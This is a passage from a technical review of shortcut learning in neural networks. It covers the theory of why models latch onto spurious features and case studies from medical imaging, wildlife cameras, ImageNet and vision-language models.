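0.5 × w_shape − 2 × w_background ≥ 1

Adding them shows that w_shape must be at least 2. The smallest solution is w_shape = 2 and w_background = 0, so in the limit the model ignores the background. But the shape's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, while the background's settles near 1.5. Even after a million steps, a background five times as strong as usual would outweigh the shape.

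### Two skews in the data

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use a similar dataset of cows and camels on grass and sand. They attribute the slow correction to statistical skew, which means that one combination of label and background has many more examples than the other. They prove that the ratio of the background's contribution to the shape's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

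To test this on neural networks, researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Duplicates add no new images, so they don't change which classifier has the maximum margin. Networks trained on the unbalanced data still relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs.

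In other datasets, even the maximum-margin classifier uses the background. The example above doesn't show this because every animal in it has an equally clear shape. Suppose that some cows on grass are partly hidden, so their shape feature is only 0.1, while the few animals on unusual backgrounds are all clearly visible. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10 to give the hidden cows a margin of 1. The maximum-margin classifier instead has w_shape = 3.33 and w_background = 0.33. These weights give a hidden cow on grass a margin of 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and a visible cow on a beach a margin of 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. But a hidden cow on a beach has a margin of 0.33 − 0.67, which is negative, so the model misclassifies it however long training continues.

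Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. The majority group is larger, so it is likely to contain more of the rare, difficult examples, which need large weights if the classifier uses only the intended feature. Classifying the majority partly by background and the remaining examples by shape can take smaller weights. The researchers confirmed on images of handwritten digits that the smallest sufficient weights grow with the number of examples, but they only suspect that difficult examples are the reason.

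They also show how strongly the background weight depends on this difference. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by the intended feature alone, divided by the size needed to classify everyone that way. If the background is +1 or −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_background ≤ 1/r − 1

If the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the weight cannot be positive. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. Changing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any example whose margin was close to 1.

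These proofs cover linear models with an intended feature that predicts the label perfectly. For these models, removing both skews removes the reliance on background. Nagarajan and colleagues expect that neural networks on harder tasks can also fail in other ways.

### Simple features

In the cow example, both features are equally easy to compute. But in real images, shape is much harder to compute from pixels than the colour of a meadow, and training tends to find simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined simplicity precisely by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If a feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

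In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 banded features, any of which could predict the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the features between examples to find out which ones the networks used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect. The result was the same with 249 banded features, and with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The banded features were learnable, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy.

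Images gave the same result. The researchers placed a handwritten zero above each photograph of a car and a handwritten one above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that predicted the label with only 95% accuracy, alongside complex seven-band features that each predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on the test and fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. Tuning the learning rate and other settings did not help. Simplicity bias therefore lowered even the ordinary test score, whereas an arbitrary choice among near-optimal models would have barely affected it.

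These datasets make the features easy to separate and sharply different in complexity. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such work used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. But results on the order of learning extend to real data. *Position*, a 2026 paper on training dynamics (not the evaluation paper with the same short title in the first section), reviews evidence that networks first learn the average difference between classes, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. Early in training, language models similarly develop a part that predicts each word from the one before it. The paper also raises the possibility that training may instead favour frequent patterns, which in natural data often happen to be simple.

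### How one feature slows another

A network that learns the background first could still learn the shape afterwards, depending partly on how much its remaining errors affect the weights. In the cow example, every training example initially counts by 0.5 in the weight updates. Once the background contributes about 2.6, an animal on its usual background counts by only about 0.05, because the model already classifies it confidently. These animals make up 95% of the data and would all have provided evidence for shape, so the weight on shape now grows about a fifth as fast as at the start.

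*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples, using an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model.

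Their simplest demonstration has two classes of points arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents slightly apart, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could fit through. The network now used only one coordinate and placed its boundary very close to the points. Longer training and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not make it learn the curve.

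If confident answers cause the problem, limiting confidence should help. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the network's output to stop the network from continuing to lower the loss by becoming more confident about the first feature. They tested it on telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% on blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6%, while accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%.

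They also tested the penalty on handwritten digits whose colour usually agreed with the label in training and usually disagreed in the test. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. This is weaker evidence of starvation because the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, while colour predicted about 85%. A network therefore had reason to favour colour even without starvation. The penalised network also learned colour, but was less confident about it, so shape could override it.

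*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a more recent proof that avoids the wide-network approximation. It studies an ordinary two-layer network that receives new examples at every training step. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry is a shortcut that usually equals the label. In a very short first phase, the weights on the third entry take the signs that make it useful. Those weights then grow exponentially, and the network soon relies entirely on the shortcut. The network also starts to learn the intended pattern, but from a much smaller base. As the margins grow on examples where the shortcut matches the label, the training signal for the intended pattern weakens and its growth nearly stops.

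LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on the typical examples and zero on the exceptions, even when the network has enough data that it could learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the share stays fixed, the errors on the exceptions eventually stop the shortcut from growing. In simulations with enough exceptions, some of the network's units began to learn the intended pattern after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, so the finished network contained both.

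### Predictive features and available features

Size, simplicity and frequency all make a feature easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) groups such properties under availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. It distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label. Availability also affects what models learn, so the more predictive feature does not always have more influence.

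Hermann and colleagues created data with two features and varied reliability and availability independently. The intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut was less reliable, but they made it more available by multiplying it by a constant. The two features were correlated, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, and so they measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that classifier did.

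When the features were equally reliable, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less reliable. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut was 85% reliable and 64 times as strong as the intended feature, networks with more layers relied on it more. In the image experiments, the features were the colours of a circle and a square. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was made larger, even if that colour was the less reliable guide.

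Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict the cow example. The two cases probably differ in how far training had gone. The classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap, so a linear model's loss has a single lowest point. Doubling the size of a feature halves its weight at that point and leaves the predictions unchanged. The cow model relies on background because its training has not yet approached its limit. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer kept the bias, and Hermann and colleagues derive a matching result for very wide two-layer networks.

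The researchers then used Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. As the background predicted the label more reliably in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes did not alter how well the background predicted the label, so the improvement is good evidence that availability has an effect of its own.

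A feature can be highly available even if it takes up little of the image. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Within each class, they set the same pixel to the same extreme colour. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 15.6% on normal test images, compared with 94.0% after normal training. The objects were still recognisable, but the altered pixel predicted the class perfectly and its position never varied within a class.

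### What the loss rewards

Simplicity bias and starvation explain why a network learns the shortcut early, but they don't fully explain why it keeps the shortcut once the examples that break it are the main source of error. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace part of the reason to the loss function. They took a problem like the cow example and added 298 random numbers to each input. The intended feature always equalled the label, while the shortcut was ten times as large but agreed with the label in only 90% of cases.

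A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but when the researchers reversed the correlation, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. Unfinished training was not the cause, since the model had made 50,000 passes through the data and its training loss was about a billionth.

The model had used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions from their random numbers. Suppose it multiplies each exception's random numbers by that exception's label, adds the results feature by feature, and uses the sums as weights. This raises the margin of every exception in proportion to d, the number of random features, while the effect on other examples is random and grows only with √d. With enough random features, the model can therefore correct the exceptions without disturbing the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that combining the shortcut with memorisation can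 need smaller weights than relying mainly on the intended feature, so the maximum-margin classifier uses this combination. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

The logistic loss leads to this classifier because it keeps falling as margins grow and does not require the margins to be equal. Puli and colleagues propose losses that rise again once a margin passes a chosen value. Training then pushes all margins towards that value. In the cow example, equal margins would require

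0.5 × w_shape + 2 × w_background = 0.5 × w_shape − 2 × w_background

which is possible only if the background weight is zero. The output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues has the same effect, so Puli and colleagues included it in their comparison. They used the celebrity photographs, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of particular social groups correlate with the label "toxic". These are the accuracies on the worst-served group:

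| | Celebrities | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, settings chosen using group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Output penalty, settings chosen using group labels | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Standard loss, no group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Output penalty, no group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty improved results by seven to thirteen points in every comparison, although each figure averages only two runs. The loss is therefore one cause of the reliance on shortcuts, but changing it fixes only part of the problem.

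Ordinary training settings also have a large effect. On the celebrity photographs, different learning rates and penalties on large weights changed the standard loss's score by more than 20 points. This may be why it scored 72.8% here and 40.4% in the earlier experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps keep the margins from growing too far. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) supports a related explanation, in which confident mistakes on the exceptions cause large updates that disrupt the parts of the network that use the shortcut. With small learning rates, those parts stay intact and the network memorises the exceptions instead.

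### Why the same bias is useful

Some bias towards simple rules is useful in training. Large networks can memorise even randomly assigned labels, and a common explanation for why they still do well on new examples is that gradient descent finds simple rules before it memorises. Pezeshki and colleagues agree and suggest that gradient starvation can itself prevent overfitting. If the strongest features in the training data also work in use, the network benefits from not learning weaker ones, many of which may be accidental.

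*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis, finds a gap in this explanation. The fact that training favours simple models does not explain why simple models should generalise well. Whether they do depends on the task, and the rule about grass is simple but generalises poorly.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate when the bias helps. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for N examples is

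bits to describe the rule + N × average bits per label, given the rule

A simple rule takes few bits to describe but leaves more errors to record. In the cow example, recording the correct labels takes an average of 0.29 extra bits per label if only the background is known, and none if the shape is known. Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. The background rule then gives the shorter total description up to about 3,500 examples, after which the shape rule does. If the background matched the label in every example, no amount of data would favor the shape rule. More data therefore helps only if it includes exceptions to the shortcut, which is consistent with the earlier observation that shortcuts persist in very large datasets.

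The theory also predicts that more data can do harm. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to images of coloured digits. A network could use the watermarks to predict the labels very accurately, but only after memorising many arbitrary patterns that would be useless elsewhere. Networks relied on simple features when they had little data, on the shape of the digit when they had more, and on the watermarks when they had more still. In the middle range, simplicity bias kept them from using the watermarks, which were complicated and unreliable. Across the researchers' experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks changed gradually rather than all at once. The theory treats features as separate, and they are easier to separate in digits than in photographs.

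### Larger models and broad pretraining

The small-scale experiments give little support to the idea that larger models might depend less on simple features because they can compute complicated ones more easily. Hermann and colleagues found that extra layers increased the bias. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the one-pixel shortcut reduced the accuracy of a large network, WideResNet-28-10, to 12.8%, while the much smaller LeNet-5 still reached 22.2%. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks often show more simplicity bias, and counts this as an advantage because it helps prevent overfitting.

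Developers often train language models on one kind of text after another, such as ordinary prose and then computer code. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that in models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, early training on one kind could impair later learning of another, especially in the smaller models. The larger ones appeared to use more separate sets of units for the later material. This suggests that a large model that has learned a shortcut still has more room than a small one to learn the intended feature. But the experiments varied the order of useful data and did not include a shortcut, and today's leading models are far larger than those tested.

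Making a model larger does not stop it from depending on easy patterns in the data either. According to *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), a language model can reach a low loss on a text by recognising a familiar phrase, before it has learned anything about the text's reasoning. The paper's remedy is to train a small model briefly, find the examples on which its loss stays high, and include those more often when training the main model. This made learning more even across features and lowered the loss on held-out text.

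Letting a trained model reason for longer has mixed effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a task in which language models from the first half of 2025 predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress, and their predictions got worse. Others improved or showed no clear trend. The extra reasoning came after training, so the result does not show what a larger network would learn.

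It is clearer how pretraining could help. A pretrained model has learned from broad data before developers adapt it to a task, and Marty and colleagues suggest that it already contains part of the description of a complicated feature. In the cow example, if pretraining reduced the shape rule's extra description length from 1,000 bits to 100, about 350 examples would be enough instead of 3,500. They did not test this idea, but *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) offers some support. It found that when the early layers of an image network had learned from data without the shortcut, the final layers relied more on the intended features.

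Even after a network has learned the intended features, further training can still make it depend on a shortcut. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify normal CIFAR-10 images and continued training it on images with the altered pixel, and it still adopted the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, remained sensitive to the availability of the background in Waterbirds.

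Pretraining can also add biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. Developers build them by training an existing language model on people's preferences between answers. The choice of that starting model systematically affected which values the reward model favoured, and the differences persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. This shows that later training can leave preferences from pretraining in place, although these are biases about values rather than demonstrated shortcuts.

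## Unintended features in image models

In most of the experiments on training, researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew where to look for it. But nobody has a full list of the features in an ordinary photograph or a hospital scan. Researchers alter part of an image, or test a model on images from a new source, to find out which features it uses.

### Animals at unfamiliar sites

Wildlife cameras are useful for studying the effect of backgrounds because each camera always photographs the same scene. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and by nine new cameras. Error roughly doubled on pictures from the new cameras. The mix of species probably doesn't explain the increase, because it was similar in both sets of test pictures.

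To find out how much the scenery mattered, the researchers trained another classifier on pictures cropped to a box around the animal. These are the error rates:

| | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping more than halved the error at new cameras, but the error there was still 2.4 times the error at familiar ones. Cropping removed most of the scenery, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation. The crops still differed in lighting, type of flash and viewing angle, and the rectangular boxes included a little background, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these factors.

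Training on more pictures from the same ten cameras hardly improved accuracy on cropped pictures from new cameras, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Locating animals transferred to new cameras much better than identifying their species. On a standard measure of detection, a network that only had to locate animals, and could choose the clearest of several frames, scored 84.8 at familiar cameras and 84.1 at new ones.

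### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by their shape, as people do. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture indicated different categories. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled it an Indian elephant.

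The researchers counted only the answers that matched one of the two categories. Among these, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for three other networks.

Texture is enough to classify many ordinary photographs. A network that could combine information only within patches nine pixels square had the right answer among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, which fall into 1,000 categories. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The same kind of network, trained and tested on these images, scored only 10.0% by the same measure. But a ResNet-50 trained on them went by shape in 81% of its answers to the pictures whose shape and texture conflicted. The ResNet-50 design can use shape, but training on ordinary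 photographs does little to encourage this.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the test. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image. The repainted surfaces also contained pieces of the second object's outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

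Other researchers have measured some of these problems. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people agreed less about the texture in the conflicting pictures (0.29) than about the shape (0.73), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 22.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on shape.

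Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time. A ResNet-50 trained with an older method kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a finer grid, which also breaks up small shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

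Both studies found that the older networks relied on small-scale patterns. "Texture" was probably the wrong name for these patterns, but the networks did not need the whole outline either. This dependence has since shrunk, though several compact networks still depended heavily on local shape. With a modern training method, the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the finely shuffled pictures, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. The test may also overstate how well the networks do, because most of its pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had already classified with high confidence.

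The feature a model should use also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A crop may have no useful outline when seen from above, so a model that relied on outlines would do worse.

### Identical training, different weaknesses

A test of one network says little about the next one from the same pipeline. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also adapted a larger pretrained network, BiT, to ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the new layer. They then tested all the networks on damaged versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and places. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation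 between networks in brackets:

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A ResNet-50 one standard deviation above average accuracy classified about 22% of pixelated images correctly, while one a standard deviation below classified about 17% correctly. Their accuracy on ordinary images did not usefully predict this difference. BiT networks were far more accurate on every test, so scale and pretraining helped, but their accuracy still varied much more on some damaged images than on ordinary ones.

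Average accuracy can also hide differences between networks. The ResNet-50s had nearly equal scores on ObjectNet, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 51% of its images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because networks that make more mistakes have more ways to disagree. The experiment also doesn't identify which features each network used.

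D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Clinics photograph the retina with different types of camera, and the training images came from four of them. The researchers adapted the same pretrained network ten times, each time with different starting values, and tested all ten versions on a fifth type. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

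The ten networks had similar AUCs on the ordinary test but more varied ones on the new camera. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera's test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test. Even allowing for this, chance would rarely produce the difference found (p = 0.007). Two of the networks predicted probabilities that matched actual disease rates about equally well on familiar cameras, but how well they matched differed clearly between the two networks on the new camera.

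The evidence from a third system, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Ten versions seemed to vary more in accuracy on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. To check whether small samples explained this, the researchers reassigned the skin types at random and measured the variation again. The p-value was 0.03 for type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). It was 0.29 for type II, 0.54 for type III and 0.42 for type V. By chance alone, at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory. It justifies checking each finished model on each skin type, but it does not establish that the seed affects the system's fairness.

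### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They then tested it on held-out images from both and on images from a third source, in Indiana:

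| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data than on either hospital's data alone. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH, so about nine in ten positive images came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten negative ones from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore rank most pairs of positive and negative images correctly without using any information from the lungs, though this doesn't help when all the images come from one hospital. The researchers calculated that ranking by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

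Another network, trained to recognise which hospital an image came from, correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that radiographers place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough on their own to identify it with at least 95% confidence.

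X-rays differed between departments even within a single hospital. A network could always tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

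To test more directly whether the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two. With equal rates at both, the AUC was 0.739 on mixed data from the two institutions and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed data and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana data. This is strong evidence that the network exploited the link between hospital and disease. The size of the fall in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

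These data have a built-in conflict, because a network can get the best possible score on the mixture only by using which hospital each image came from. The network scored about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so much of the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815 came from hospital information inflating the first score rather than from any special difficulty in Indiana.

### COVID-19 and the marks on the film

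In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

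The first network did very well on held-out images from the same sources as its training data but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A second network, trained on the Spanish dataset, also did well on its own held-out images and badly on the other dataset, even though the Spanish dataset had seemed safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region.

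The researchers considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks, which might have been less able to learn complicated shortcuts, had the same gap. Many of the Spanish patients might also have tested positive without any visible sign of the disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only the X-rays in which a radiologist had seen such signs.

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make negative images look like positive ones. It made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of the disease, but also changed the side markers and the edges of the image.

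Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual images, so they show how strong the effect can be but not how often it changes a diagnosis.

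DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of the disease. Even the half of its performance that it kept in Spain came partly from the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Saliency maps can also miss problems. *Mask of Truth*, which tested networks by hiding parts of medical images, warns that a network may focus on the correct region of the eye and still use the wrong feature within it.

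Better data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect particular differences between positive and negative X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three, BIMCV, supplied the positive images for the Spanish dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues combined them with negative images from a different collection. Data that pass such a check can therefore still produce a shortcut when combined with data from elsewhere.

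### Hospitals and scanners today

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that serves many tasks. Pathologists use such models to analyse stained slices of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their internal features revealed which medical centre had prepared the slide. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the features of nine of the ten models could be used to predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy.

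A model can represent the centre without using it to make a diagnosis, but the 2025 study traced the mistakes of classifiers built on these models to similarities between slides of different cancers from the same centre. PANDA-PLUS-Bench describes a later comparison of 20 models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Correcting the slides for staining differences and the features for centre differences did not eliminate the drop in performance at other centres.

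The weakness that Zech and colleagues found in 2018 therefore persists in much larger models. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in a pretrained model can spread to every system that developers build on it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trains ten models further to reduce the influence of the centre, and tests them on slides from 34 centres.

Breast screening provides evidence about products that hospitals can buy. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system with European approval on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The system gives each mammogram a score, and the researchers simulated recalling every woman whose score reached a threshold. They first chose the best single threshold for all machines, and then the best one for each:

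| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| All women recalled, single threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers detected, single threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Cancers detected, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

An executive at the developer told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The Philips figures rest on only 35 cancers, so the true detection rate with the single threshold could be anywhere from about 48% to 81%. The study does not show that the system treats the type of machine as a sign of cancer or health. The system may instead process unfamiliar images badly, which would have the same effect on women scanned with Philips machines.

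Google's screening system transferred better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. It detected 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the radiologists' 95.2%. It performed well at all five services.

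The researchers then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. It ranked the scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 for the cancers found during screening. But it marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had set the recall threshold with data from around 2016, and the trial was in 2023. After they reset the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

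A wrong threshold is easier to fix than a wrong ranking, because changing one number can bring the recall rate back into range. Separate thresholds only partly solved the problem with the Philips machines. A single setting cannot be trusted everywhere. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found differences between centres at the default setting and recommends that hospitals validate the system locally before using it.

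### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. They learn from far more varied material than ImageNet and are not trained to predict a fixed set of labels. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious correlations that these models had learned anyway.

The researchers began with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to result from a spurious correlation, such as assuming that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each of these errors, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question only if removing the feature raised accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124 correlations.

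Across 15 models, the best accuracy on the 124 original images was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored 64% to 85% on other questions from the same sources. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o initially got wrong, which partly explains the low scores, especially GPT-4o's. But models from other companies made many of the same mistakes, which suggests that they had learned similar associations.

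The study does not show how common such mistakes are. The human reviewers attributed 194 of the 11,225 errors (under 2%) to spurious correlations, but GPT-4o had screened the errors first and may have discarded other such cases. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats reliance on backgrounds as a weakness to be removed. Models can also report an absent object because it often appears alongside something in the picture. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tests for this by editing images so that objects that usually appear together no longer do.

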